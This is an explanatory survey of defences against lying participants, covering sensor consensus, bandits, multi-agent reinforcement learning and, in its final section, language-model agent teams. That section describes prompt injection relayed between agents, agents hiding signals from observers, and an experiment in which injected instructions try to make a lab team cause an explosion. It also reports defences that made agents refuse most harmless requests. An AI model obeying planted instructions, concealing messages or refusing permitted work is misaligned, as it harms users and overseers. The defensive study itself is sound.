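In average consensus, as in peer-to-peer training, each participant repeatedly replaces its value, such as a temperature, with a weighted average of its own value and its neighbours'. If the weights give every participant the same total influence, the sum of all the values never changes and every participant ends at the average of the starting values. This works in any connected network, meaning one in which a message can pass from any participant to any other. But a single participant that keeps repeating one value will eventually bring all the others to that value.

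The most common defence is W-MSR, short for Weighted Mean Subsequence Reduced. Let F be the number of lying neighbours the designer plans for, the counterpart of f̂ in model training. In each round, every participant takes these steps:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and compares them with its own.
2. Of the values above its own, it drops the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
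3. Of the values below its own, it drops the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It takes a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

If at most F of a participant's neighbours send false values, any false value it keeps falls between two honest ones. The honest participants' values therefore always stay within the range of their starting values.

Suppose five honest participants, each in contact with all the others, hold 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and F is 1. Plain averaging with equal weights brings everyone to 2 in one round. Under W-MSR, each participant holding 0 drops the 10 and stays at 0. The fifth drops one of the four zeros and averages the other three with its own 10, which gives 2.5. Its value then falls to 0.63 and 0.16 in the next two rounds. Everyone settles at 0, and the honest reading of 10 has no effect on the result.

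The squared error is 4 and the variance of the readings is 16. Their ratio is 1/4, which equals the lower bound of f̂/(n − f̂) for robust averages.

*Consensus in Networked Multi-Agent Systems with Adversaries* (LeBlanc and Koutsoukos, 2011) analyses a similar filter for agents that all hear one another and adjust their values continuously. If nobody lies, the agents settle at the trimmed mean of their starting values, so with F = 1 the ten thermometers would agree on 19.89 degrees instead of 20.00. In one of the paper's simulations, eight agents start at the integers 1 to 8. Because these values are symmetric, the agents reach the true average of 4.5 whatever F is.

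If F = 2 and an attacker hijacks the agents that started at 7 and 8 and moves them to 25 and 26, the filter still gives 4.5. The six honest starting values average 3.5, so the attack shifts the filter's result by 1, but it pulls plain averaging to about 25.5.

### Slower agreement

The filter also slows agreement, because each agent responds to fewer neighbours. LeBlanc and Koutsoukos prove that the difference between any two honest agents shrinks over time t in proportion to e^(−(n − 2F)t). With eight agents, the rate n − 2F falls from 8 without a defence to 6, 4 or 2 when F is 1, 2 or 3. Reducing disagreement to 1% of its initial value takes 0.58 seconds at a rate of 8 and 2.3 seconds at a rate of 2, whether or not any agent is lying.

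A designer can recover the lost speed by multiplying the strength of every agent's corrections by n/(n − 2F). But stronger corrections make the system less tolerant of delayed messages, because agents then overreact to out-of-date values. LeBlanc and Koutsoukos also point out that the same change could speed up the undefended system.

### More links

Plain averaging reaches agreement in any connected network, but W-MSR can fail even in a very well connected one with no misbehaving participants. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012) give an example in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*. With 100 participants, the network has two groups of 50, and each participant is linked to everyone in its own group and to exactly one member of the other. An attacker would have to remove 50 participants to split this network. But if one group starts at 0 and the other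 at 10, each participant drops the only value it receives from the other group, so no participant's value ever changes. Plain averaging with equal weights would reduce the gap to 1% of its original size in about 115 rounds.

Resilience depends on graph robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of participants, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. The network in the example above is only 1-robust.

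W-MSR guarantees agreement if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no honest participant has more than F Byzantine neighbours. To see why, suppose the honest participants have split into a group with high values and a group with low values. Some member of one group has at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside it. At most F of these are Byzantine, and the filter drops at most F more values from the other group's end of the range, so at least one honest outside value remains to move the member's value away from its group. The same argument applies until the groups merge.

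Radio can make the condition easier to meet, because a liar that broadcasts has to send the same value to everyone in range, which makes it weaker than a Byzantine participant. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) gives the exact condition for tolerating F such liars in the whole network, known as (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness. For any two separate groups, the members with at least F + 1 neighbours outside their own group must include all of one group or total at least F + 1 across both.

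Lee and Panagou also prove that an r-robust network needs at least 3r(r − 1)/2 links. The table gives this minimum for the smallest group that can be (2F + 1)-robust, which has 4F + 1 participants.

| F | Participants | Links for plain averaging | Links for (2F + 1)-robustness | Links if everyone is connected to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 30 | 36 |
| 3 | 13 | 12 | 63 | 78 |
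| 5 | 21 | 20 | 165 | 210 |

The defence needs at least nine of the ten possible links in a network of five participants, and more than eight times as many links as plain averaging in a network of 21. These links use energy and bandwidth continuously, and robots have to stay within range of more neighbours, which limits how far they can spread out.

The increase is smaller for large networks with small F. For F = 1, every participant needs at least three neighbours, so 100 participants need at least 150 links, compared with 99 for plain averaging. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram also studied networks with random links. For 1,000 participants, their formula suggests that such a network becomes connected at about seven links per participant and 3-robust at about 11. Checking whether a network is r-robust is coNP-complete for any r of 2 or more, so no known method can do it quickly for every large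 network.

This requirement arises partly because W-MSR uses a simple local rule, for which each node needs information only about its own neighbours. If malicious nodes have to send the same message to all their neighbours, other algorithms need only the 2F + 1 separate paths that Byzantine agreement requires, but they usually assume that every node has a map of the whole network.

### Relaying messages

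*Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) extends W-MSR by having participants relay one another's values, which can make up for missing links. Each message records the path it took, because a liar can alter the values it relays as well as its own and so produce many false values. A participant therefore drops, from both the highest and the lowest values it receives, the largest set that F liars could have produced between them.

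Suppose four participants, A, B, C and D, form a ring and hold 0, 0, 10 and 10. With F = 1 and no relaying, A drops the 10 from its neighbour D and stays at 0. B, C and D keep their starting values for the same reason.

If messages can travel two hops, A receives three values of 10: D's own value and two copies of C's, one through B and one through D. D could have forged its own value and the copy it relayed, and C could have forged both copies of its value, but no single node could have forged all three. A therefore drops two and averages the third with its own 0 and B's 0, which gives 3.33. The other three update in the same way, and all four converge to 5, the true average.

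A fifth link across the ring would also have solved the problem. Relaying makes that link unnecessary, but each participant then receives four values per round instead of two, and some may arrive late. However far messages travel, each participant still needs at least 2F neighbours, and honest participants must be in the majority. Messages also have to travel further in a larger ring. With 100 participants and one liar, Yuan and Ishii's guarantee requires 50 hops.

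One simulation used 100 sensors on a square grid, with up to 11 malicious sensors and different radio ranges. A run succeeded if the honest sensors, starting from random values between 0 and 100, came within 1 of each other by round 70. Two-hop messages raised the success rate for almost every number of attackers, especially with six or fewer and a short radio range, but a third hop added little. Some runs without attackers failed because agreement was too slow. Relaying messages both protects agreement and speeds it up, so it can recover some of the time that filtering takes if the radios have spare capacity.

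### Keeping a weight on one's own value

Instead of dropping values, a participant can limit everyone else's influence by holding on to its own starting value. Ballotta, Como and colleagues (2022), in *Can Competition Outperform Collaboration?*, propose the update

new value = λ × own starting value + (1 − λ) × weighted average of neighbours' current values

where λ is between 0 and 1. They call λ = 0 full collaboration, which is ordinary consensus, and λ = 1 full competition, in which everyone ignores everyone else. Raising λ reduces the error that liars cause but increases the error from honest participants failing to agree.

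The five participants from the earlier example illustrate both effects. The table shows the values they settle on under each rule, first when everyone is honest and then when the fifth participant always falsely reports 10. The typical error is the root-mean-square distance from the true average of 2.

| Rule | All honest: the four that start at 0 | All honest: the one that starts at 10 | All honest: typical error | Fifth lies: the four honest participants (true average 0) |
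|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 10.00 |
| λ = 0.1 | 1.84 | 2.65 | 0.33 | 6.92 |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.11 | 5.56 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| W-MSR, F = 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

A λ of 0.1 loses little accuracy when everyone is honest, but it gives weak protection here because the liar is one of only four neighbours. Of these four rules, plain averaging gives the lowest expected typical error when the chance of a lie is below about 10%, λ = 0.1 does so between 10% and 19%, and W-MSR does so above that. The λ rule also has no cut-off for extreme values, so a false report of 1,000 would move the honest participants 100 times as far as one of 10, whereas W-MSR would drop both.

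*Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (Ballotta, Como and colleagues, 2022) proves that plain averaging beats every positive λ, the weight each participant gives its own initial measurement, if all participants follow the rule. This is true even if some start with badly wrong measurements. If some are malicious and never change their values, the best λ is always strictly between 0 and 1. Under the paper's assumptions, a single stubborn participant makes plain averaging so inaccurate that the others would do better to ignore everybody. This holds even if the stubborn participant's value is ordinary, because everyone ends up at that value instead of the average.

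In simulations of 100 agents with three or four neighbours each, the best λ was often between 0.1 and 0.2. It rose as the attack became stronger or when several liars surrounded the same honest agent. One λ applies to every neighbour in every situation, whereas a learned policy could vary how cautious an agent is. More links usually reduced the error. But when nearby agents formed dense clusters, the liar in the most damaging position could use a cluster to spread its influence, and extending the radio range sometimes increased the error.

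The journal paper also compares the λ rule with W-MSR on a sparse network of 100 agents, two of them misbehaving. Each agent had three neighbours, too few for W-MSR's guarantee to hold with even one misbehaving agent. The researchers set F to 1 because a higher value would have kept the agents at their starting values. The λ rule had the lower error and also did better in tests on other sparse networks.

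The comparison favours the λ rule in two ways. W-MSR ran in networks it was not designed for, and the researchers chose λ with a formula that uses the number and positions of the misbehaving agents, which a real designer would not know. They report that the error changes little when λ is somewhat above or below its best value, which reduces the second problem. The misbehaving agents sent noisy values around a constant and did not adapt to the defence. Every run included misbehaving agents, so the comparison does not measure which rule loses less performance when there are none. The small example suggests that a smaller loss in that case is the λ rule's main advantage, provided that participants can tolerate never quite agreeing. Temperature sensors usually can, but robots that have to meet at one point cannot.

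### Trust from radio signals

W-MSR and the λ rule both treat honest outliers as suspect because they use only the reported values. A radio message also carries physical evidence about its sender, which can help detect a Sybil attack, where one machine pretends to be many participants to outvote the honest ones. A receiver can measure how strongly a signal arrives from each direction, and this directional profile is very similar for signals from the same transmitter. If several supposed robots share a profile, they are probably one machine.

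Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, turn such evidence into a trust score between 0 and 1 for every message. Individual scores can be wrong, but they must average above one half for honest senders and below it for malicious ones. Each participant subtracts one half from every score, keeps a running total for each neighbour, and uses messages only from neighbours whose total is zero or higher.

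Suppose each score is either 1 or 0 and is right 70% of the time. The chance of misjudging a given neighbour is then at most 1.8% after 50 messages and 0.03% after 100, by a standard bound on sums of random values. At ten messages a second, 100 messages take ten seconds.

Wrongly distrusting an honest participant early on can have lasting effects. Suppose four participants hold 0 and a fifth, who is honest, holds 10. In the first round, the four distrust the fifth and stay at 0, while the fifth trusts them and moves to the average, 2. Even if everyone trusts everyone from then on, plain averaging settles at 0.4, because the first round lost most of the information in the reading of 10. With full trust from the start, it would have settled at 2.

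Yemini and colleagues have participants collect trust scores for a while before they start averaging, and prove that the likely distortion shrinks exponentially as this observation window gets longer. Honest participants can then agree even if the number of liars exceeds the classical limit of half the network's connectivity (the number of separate paths between participants). If nobody lies and the window is long enough, the result is very likely to be the true consensus value, but participants can't act on it until the window ends.

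*Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues, 2025) removes the idle window by combining trust scores with the λ rule. Robots start averaging at once, with a large weight on their own starting values, and reduce this weight as they become surer which neighbours they can trust. In the five-participant example, λ = 0.1 leaves the group at 1.84 and 2.65, and λ = 0.01 at 1.98 and 2.06. As λ approaches zero, every participant approaches 2.

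How fast λ falls determines what the robots lose. If it falls slowly, each robot keeps adding its starting value back into the average after the early mistakes have stopped, so the mistakes fade and the group reaches the undistorted result, but late. If it falls quickly, the group agrees sooner on a less accurate value. The observation window is the special case in which λ stays at 1 and then drops to 0. According to the 2025 paper, an earlier proof shows that a decaying λ recovers the ordinary consensus value when there are no adversaries, so the loss in that case is a delay.

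This method needs no extra links and no estimate of how many robots send false data. The honest robots only need a network in which ordinary averaging would work. Some earlier designs instead had robots build triangular meshes as they moved, or steered them to keep the network dense enough for W-MSR.

The guarantees depend on the trust scores being independent and right on average, and on senders being unable to manipulate them. Signal profiles cover fewer cases than the theory does. They can expose an invented robot, but not a real one with a broken thermometer or hijacked software, because it transmits from its own position just as an honest robot does. If the participant reporting 10 is such a robot, the others will trust it and shift their own values towards 10.

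### Vehicle platoons

In a platoon, a line of automated vehicles drives close together, and each one adjusts its speed to the vehicles ahead. If a vehicle cannot rely on radio messages from the others, it needs a larger gap, so the platoon takes up more road. With a radio message, a vehicle can respond almost as soon as the one in front brakes. With only its own sensors, it has to wait until they detect that the gap is closing. If both vehicles brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by their speed multiplied by the delay before the rear vehicle brakes.

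The following figures are invented to illustrate the size of the effect. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a car travels 2.5 metres during a 0.1-second radio delay and 12.5 metres during a 0.5-second delay with its own sensors. Adding a safety margin of 5 metres makes the gaps between cars 7.5 and 17.5 metres. If each car is 5 metres long, a lane carries 7,200 cars an hour with radio and 4,000 without it. Relying only on the cars' own sensors would therefore reduce the lane's capacity by 44%, even if nobody ever attacked.

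Falling back on the sensors only after an alarm avoids only part of this loss, because the cars must already be far enough apart to brake safely when the alarm comes. If a car following at 7.5 metres stops trusting its radio and the car ahead then brakes hard, the two collide, because the following car needs a gap of 12.5 metres. Widening the gap by the required 10 metres takes ten seconds at a speed difference of one metre per second. To avoid a collision during that time, the platoon would always have to keep gaps of at least 12.5 metres, which reduces the lane's capacity to about 5,100 cars an hour and leaves only about a third of the gain that radio offers over sensors alone. Unlike a replicated server, which can hold back its answer while it switches to a slower procedure, a moving car has to be safe throughout the switch.

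A false alarm has the same effects as a real one, so a platoon benefits from evidence that separates honest vehicles from spoofed ones before it narrows its gaps. Ballotta and colleagues tested their combination of radio trust and a decaying λ on simulated platoons with spoofed vehicles, and report that it was effective. A platoon could keep wide gaps while it collects trust scores and narrow them as confidence grows, so honest vehicles would take up extra road space only at the start of a journey.

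Besides spoofing vehicles, attackers can hijack real ones. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) describes an attack that enters a car over Bluetooth and spreads to safety-critical control units. Because the hijacked car is a real vehicle in its proper place, the direction of its signal does not reveal the attack.

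Another attack in the survey replays old sensor readings to hide what a machine is really doing. To catch it, the controller can add small random variations to its commands and check that the readings respond to them, since replayed readings won't. But these variations make control slightly worse all the time, even when every reading is genuine.

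## Can agents that learn to act together be cautious without cooperating worse?

In simple tests, learning agents can be cautious and still cooperate well if they adjust their caution to how their teammates behave. The sensors in the previous section apply one fixed rule to every neighbour, but a learning agent can start by trusting a teammate and rely on it less once that teammate does harm. In simulated StarCraft battles, one defended team won 99.4% of games when there was no attacker, about as many as an undefended team. Agents that learn to expect the worst from every teammate lose more performance, and several studies do not measure this loss.

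### Regret and corruption budgets

This question has been answered most precisely for the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error. An agent repeatedly chooses one of K options, called arms, and receives a random reward whose average depends on the arm. It doesn't know these averages, so it has to try every arm. Its regret is the reward it can expect to lose over T rounds compared with always choosing the best arm. If the best arm has an average reward of 0.9 and another has 0.8, the gap Δ is 0.1, and choosing the worse arm 200 times adds 20 to the regret.

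Agents that face the same bandit arms can share what they learn. Dubey and Pentland (2020), in *Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making*, explain that the lowest regret each of M agents can achieve over T rounds is of order (ln T)/M. Ten cooperating agents can therefore each have about a tenth of the regret they would have alone, but a defence against adversaries may reduce this gain.

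*Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2026) limits the attacker to a corruption budget, C. In every round, the attacker may change the reward that each arm would give each agent. C is calculated by taking the largest change to any arm for each agent in each round, then adding these up. The attacker must make its changes before the agents choose their arms, so it uses part of its budget on rewards that no agent sees.

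### How DeMABAR limits the damage

Hu and colleagues' algorithm, DeMABAR, divides the rounds into epochs, each about twice as long as the last. In every epoch, each agent takes these steps:

1. It estimates how far each arm falls short of the best one, using only data from the previous epoch.
2. It chooses arms at random, giving an arm with twice the estimated gap about a quarter as many tries. It never drops an arm completely.
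3. It sends its neighbours its total reward and number of tries for each arm.
4. For each arm, it ignores neighbours that made too few tries, then takes a trimmed mean of the remaining averages. It trims a share α from each end, where α is the share of dishonest neighbours the designer plans for.

An agent misled by false rewards can recover because no arm is eliminated. Corruption in one epoch causes extra pulls of poor arms in later epochs, but the number of extra pulls halves with each epoch, so their total stays proportional to the corruption.

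For V agents who all hear one another, the guaranteed limit on each agent's regret is of the order of

(1 / (1 − 2α)) × (C/V + the sum over the worse arms of (ln T)² / (VΔ))

plus a term that grows more slowly with T. If the attacker can reach at most a share α of each agent's neighbours, trimming removes its influence and the C/V term disappears, however large C is.

When C = 0, only the second part remains. It is larger than the best possible regret by two factors: 1/(1 − 2α), which is 2.5 for α = 0.3 and applies whether or not anyone lies, and ln T, which is about 10.8 for 50,000 rounds. Setting α to zero removes the first factor, but any corruption then counts in full. A designer faces the same choice when setting f̂ for a trimmed mean.

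An agent working alone can achieve regret of order (ln T)/Δ for each worse arm. Ignoring constant factors, DeMABAR's guarantee beats this only if V is larger than (ln T)/(1 − 2α), which is about 27 agents in this example. The guarantee is an upper bound on regret, so smaller groups may still gain from cooperating, but this is not assured.

### Byzantine agents in a bandit problem

A Byzantine agent has no limit on how much it can corrupt. Since it could also alter any message it relays, Hu and colleagues let agents use only messages from their direct neighbours. The designer also has to know an upper limit on the share of Byzantine neighbours. The guarantee for honest agents then has the same form as before, except that C drops out and V becomes the size of the smallest relevant neighbourhood.

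Some of the loss is unavoidable when Byzantine agents are present. Hu and colleagues cite a lower bound by Zhu and colleagues that contains the same factor, 1/(1 − 2α). That bound grows with ln T instead of (ln T)², and nobody yet knows whether an algorithm can close the gap.

The experiments had 10 or 20 arms and lasted 50,000 rounds. In one set, the attacker replaced good arms' rewards with zero until its budget ran out. DeMABAR had lower regret than every other method, whether the attacker targeted all the agents or concentrated on a few. The regret of a competing method designed for Byzantine agents kept growing almost in proportion to the number of rounds.

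In the Byzantine test, two agents lied, and each honest agent had at most one of them as a neighbour. DeMABAR again did best, but IND-FTRL, an algorithm in which agents never communicate, did about as well. Hu and colleagues suggest that the network was too small for cooperation to help much, which fits the estimate of 27 agents. All the main experiments included an attacker, so they do not measure how much the defence reduces the gain from cooperation when every agent is honest.

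### Expecting the worst from a teammate

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents share a reward that depends on what they do together, so a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that avoids relying on teammates can miss most of that reward. In a bandit problem, by contrast, one agent's choice does not affect the rewards from another's arms.

This example uses invented figures to illustrate the point. Two agents work side by side for ten rounds. In each round, an agent can do a small job alone, which is worth 4 points, or start a joint job, which is worth 10 points if the teammate does its part and nothing otherwise. An honest teammate does its part 90% of the time and a hostile one 10% of the time. The belief-based agent begins by assuming a 50% chance that its teammate is honest, updates that estimate after each joint job, and starts another only if it expects more than 4 points from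 it.

| Policy | Expected total, honest teammate | Expected total, hostile teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Always start the joint job | 90 | 10 |
| Assume the worst and work alone | 40 | 40 |
| Act on a belief about the teammate | 85 | 36 |

Worst-case training leads to the second policy, which loses 50 when the teammate is honest, while the belief-based policy loses 5. Most of that smaller loss occurs because one honest teammate in ten fails the first joint job by accident. The agent then works alone for the remaining rounds and gets no further evidence that could correct its mistake.

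Worst-case training can also go wrong earlier, during the search for weaknesses, which often involves training some agents to make others fail. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) explains that when the agents share a reward, they learn to sabotage themselves, which blocks the task and stops further learning. Its remedy, *Rational Policy Gradient*, allows only policies that would be the best response to some possible partner. This rules out pointless sabotage while still allowing agents that are awkward to work with.

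### Acting on a belief

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applies the belief-based approach to games with at most one hostile agent. It argues that earlier methods, some of which treated all teammates as hostile, were too conservative because an attacker is unlikely to control everyone.

In half of the training games every agent was honest, and in the other half one randomly chosen agent was hostile. Each agent has a small neural network that estimates which teammates are hostile from the agent's own observations so far, and the agent's policy uses this estimate as an input. Li and colleagues prove that, as a game goes on indefinitely, the ideal version of this policy does at least as well as the best policy without such an estimate, whoever is hostile. The proof does not cover the early rounds, when the agent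 still has little evidence.

Li and colleagues tested their method on a two-agent matching game, a food-gathering game and a StarCraft battle of four marines against three. Against an attacker trained to do as much harm as possible, the agents came close to the best achievable scores of 50, 1 and 20 respectively, and did about as well as agents that were told the attacker's identity. Without an attacker, they scored about the same as agents trained with MAPPO, the undefended method that this one builds on.

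In the battle, the hostile marine misled a version without beliefs by advancing as if to help. Two weakened marines retreated behind it, which left a third exposed to enemy fire. The belief-based marines did not make this mistake.

The scores without an attacker are equal partly because of how the researchers chose the final policy. During training, they saved versions that had become more robust without losing cooperative score. A designer could sensibly do the same, but we can't tell from the test how often training produces a robust policy that cooperates worse.

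### Training against limited attacks

Later work has kept adversarial training but limited the attacker. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that first forces one agent to take a harmful action. For the next three steps, it does the same to the teammates that react most strongly, since they are probably trying to help. The paper's defence, WALL, trains a team against this attack.

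The table shows the average percentage of battles won in six StarCraft scenarios. All the methods build on QMIX, a standard way to train cooperating agents.

| Training | No attack | Random harmful actions | Wolfpack attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, undefended | 98.7 | 78.6 | 39.4 |
| Against random actions | 99.3 | 89.4 | 63.5 |
| RARL: attacker tailored to the team | 92.5 | 78.0 | 52.5 |
| RAP: several such attackers | 94.7 | 86.0 | 58.5 |
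| ROMANCE: varied single-agent attacks | 97.0 | 87.8 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.4 |

Without an attack, RARL loses about six points and WALL loses nothing measurable. Much of RARL's loss comes from unreliable training. In one scenario, RARL averaged 84%, but results varied by about 34 points between runs, so at least one run probably failed badly.

The undefended team wins almost every battle, so this test could easily miss a small loss in performance, because a team might fight less efficiently and still win. A harder benchmark would be more informative. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used SMACv2, in which random variation makes winning harder. Its new method, IBAL, did better without an attack than the other methods tested.

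IBAL splits the team into two random groups in each training game. It hides the groups from each other and sometimes replaces an agent's action with one as unrelated as possible to what the other group is doing. Some games have no such attack because the smaller group can be empty. The attacks become more frequent only while the team succeeds often enough.

Both papers found that attacks in training can be too strong. In a battle with eight marines, WALL learned best when the attack hit three of the helpers, and worse when it hit four. IBAL also did worse in one scenario when the smaller group could contain more than one agent.

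Training on one attack does not guarantee protection from another. WALL's win rate fell sharply under IBAL's attack, even though WALL had resisted every attack tested in its own paper.

### Repairing messages

Some teams learn to exchange messages, usually lists of numbers, and a hostile agent can disrupt the team by sending false ones while its other actions look normal. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, try to repair false messages instead of discarding them. One neural network estimates whether a message is malicious. If so, a second network tries to reconstruct the message an honest sender would have sent. The second network is also trained on honest messages and learns to leave them unchanged, so a false alarm should do little harm.

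They tested this filter on simulated cars that have to cross junctions without colliding. With one junction, the cars succeeded 99.9% of the time without an attack, 87.2% under attack, and 96.4% under attack with the filter. With four junctions, the figures were 94.9%, 88.8% and 93.2%, but the last two are uncertain by seven or eight percentage points.

The filter works less well against an attacker that adapts to it. Retraining the attacker against a fixed filter lowered the team's score by about 30% in one version of a hunting game and 20% in another. Xue and colleagues then trained a collection of attackers and filters against one another, which raised the team's expected score in all their tests. The score rose from 40.7 to 41.8 in one version of the hunting game and from 31.9 to 35.4 in the other.

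The main results include no score for the filter without an attacker, so the remaining 3.5-point shortfall at the single junction could come from the attack, the filter or both. An attacker was also present throughout the filter's training, so its training included no teams in which every message was honest.

### When only some agents need to agree

Many joint tasks need only a few participants. If lifting a box takes at least three robots, a team of six only has to make sure that one or two don't try to lift it by themselves. Unlike replicated servers, the six robots do not all have to make the same decision.

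Mao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *IBGP*, call this the Imperfect Byzantine Generals Problem. Each agent starts out either willing or unwilling to act. The task needs k agents, and the designer plans for t liars. A solution must ensure that either no honest agents act or at least k do, and that at least k act if all the honest agents are willing.

A single vote is not enough, because a liar can give different agents different answers. Suppose k = 3, t = 1, three honest agents are willing, and an agent acts if it counts four willing agents, including itself. The liar tells two of the honest agents it is willing and tells the third it is not. The first two count four and act, but the third counts three and does not, so the attempt fails.

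Mao and colleagues' protocol repeats the vote:

1. Every willing agent announces that it is willing.
2. In each later round, an agent remains willing only if it counts at least k + t willing agents.
3. A shared random source decides when to stop, and nobody knows in advance which round is the last.
4. After the last round, an agent that is still willing acts if it counts at least k.

In the example, the third agent withdraws. In the next round, the other two can count at most three willing agents, even with the liar's support, so they withdraw too. The liar succeeds only if the voting stops between these two withdrawals. If the number of rounds is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20, the chance of this is at most 5%.

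The protocol can tolerate almost half of the agents being liars if the task needs few participants, compared with just under a third for classical agreement, which solves a different problem. If the task needs k agents and up to t agents are liars, the protocol needs k + t honest agents, or k + 2t agents in total, to guarantee action when all the honest agents are willing. A team of 20 can therefore tolerate nine liars if the task needs two agents, but only five if it needs ten. Classical agreement tolerates six in a team of that size. Relaxing the requirement helps most when k is less than about a third of the team.

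The protocol also makes an honest team miss opportunities. With k = 3 and t = 1, three willing agents withdraw even though they could do the job. Suppose all six members of a team are honest and each is willing 70% of the time, independently of the others. At least three are willing 93% of the time, but the protocol lets them act only when at least four are, which happens 74% of the time.

Mao and colleagues' main results do not measure how much performance caution loses when no agent is lying. They give each method's score with liars as a percentage of its own score without them, so a method that rarely acts could still get 100%. The liars in these tests could falsify messages but not take harmful actions. Two earlier defences for learned communication are AME, which relies on majorities, and ADMAC, which estimates how reliable each message is.

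| Task | Honest agents | Agents needed | Liars | Mao and colleagues' protocol | AME | ADMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 4 | 2 | 1 | 96.1% | 62.4% | 25.6% |
| Hunting, larger team | 20 | 4 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 54.1% |
| Arriving together | 3 | 2 | 1 | 96.7% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| StarCraft ambush | 3 | 2 | 1 | 51.5% | training failed | training failed |

In the ambush, two agents have to strike an enemy at the same time, and the enemy shoots them while they wait. With k + t = 3, the protocol guarantees a strike only when all three honest agents are willing. Waiting for the third agent gives the enemy more time to shoot, a danger the agents don't face in a hallway. This may explain much of the lower score.

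### Unfamiliar teammates

Nearly all this evidence comes from games and simulators with one or two hostile agents. The team's size is usually fixed, and its members have trained together. A deployed team is more likely to lose a member or gain one that hasn't trained with the others.

Lee and colleagues disabled one random unit before the battle to test how teams cope with losing a member. IBAL still won about 88% of battles in two scenarios, while most other methods did much worse. This robustness could help even a team that never faces an attacker, because machines also break down.

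Honest agents that have not trained with the others are a harder case. Li and colleagues' agents learn to recognise hostility by comparing attackers with honest teammates that have learned the same habits. An honest robot from another manufacturer might pursue the same goal differently, and the others could mistake it for an attacker, just as a server can mistake a hospital with unusual patients for an attacker. They would then stop relying on it, and a test in which all the honest agents have trained together would not detect this loss of cooperation.

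## What do defences cost teams of language-model agents?

How much performance a team loses to a defence depends mainly on how the defence makes agents careful. In one experiment, agents given a general warning about malicious messages accepted 52% of harmless but unusual requests, down from 87% without it. Giving the agents a false memory of having resisted an attack protected them about as well and caused no measurable loss. In tests on newer models, most defences caused little or no loss on ordinary tasks, but those tests were small, and no defence worked against every attack.

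### When messages are free text

These agents are language models that write to one another and use tools such as web browsers and code editors. A language model receives its instructions and other agents' reports as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence planted in a report for an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A dishonest agent can use it to change the honest agents' goals, whereas a false thermometer reading can shift a trimmed mean but can't change how it is calculated.

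An agent misled by a malicious instruction can mislead others by passing it on. The agent usually rewords the instruction, so a filter that searches for known wording may miss it.

Free-text answers also can't be averaged the way numbers can. If one agent recommends selling a building and another recommends renovating it, no answer lies halfway between. A computer can turn each text into a list of numbers and average the lists, but it can't reliably turn the average back into a sensible recommendation. The team has to pick one answer, vote on a few fixed options or have another language model write a summary, but a planted instruction can mislead that model.

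Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that individually safe agents can form an unsafe team. Two agents can also hide signals in messages that look ordinary, even to an observer who reads everything they send. The guarantees for replicated servers and sensor networks assume that messages have a fixed format and a fixed meaning, so they do not automatically apply to language-model agents.

### The security tax experiment

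Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured both the protection a defence provides and its side effects. They simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents, including a project manager, a literature specialist and a technician who controls a robot. The manager received a legitimate research task and began delegating it. After the team had processed two messages, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one of the five agents other than the manager and the technician. The attack succeeded if the team ordered the robot to mix chemicals that would explode.

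They tested four defences, each applied to every agent:

- Passive instructions tell the agent to watch for suspicious messages and not to comply with them.
- Active instructions also tell it to warn the others.
- A passive vaccine is a false memory in which the agent received a malicious request and refused it.
- An active vaccine is a false memory in which it also warned the others.

The vaccines used remembered attacks unrelated to explosions, such as a request that the agent ship the laboratory's microscopes to an outside address.

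The team ran each defence, and an undefended laboratory, 36 times on each of five OpenAI models. To test whether the defences made agents less helpful, the team also sent six harmless but unusual requests to each of 30 agents with realistic message histories. The paper reports 5,400 trials for this second experiment, but 30 agents, six requests, five models and five conditions make 4,500. The published percentages fit the lower total, which works out to 180 trials for each model and condition.

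| Defence | Attacks that failed, five-model average | Harmless requests accepted, five-model average | Attacks that failed, GPT-4o of August 2024 | Harmless requests accepted, GPT-4o of August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% | 80.6% | 91.7% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% | 100% | 26.1% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% | 100% | 91.7% |
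| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% | 94.4% | 92.2% |

The acceptance averages are the ones the paper reports. Averaging its figures for the five models gives slightly different results, such as 53.5% for passive instructions, but the pattern is the same.

With active instructions, GPT-4o refused five out of six harmless requests, yet this defence would have scored perfectly in an evaluation that counted only explosions. The vaccines did not measurably change how often agents accepted harmless requests, perhaps because they include an example of a malicious request, while the instructions give only a general warning.

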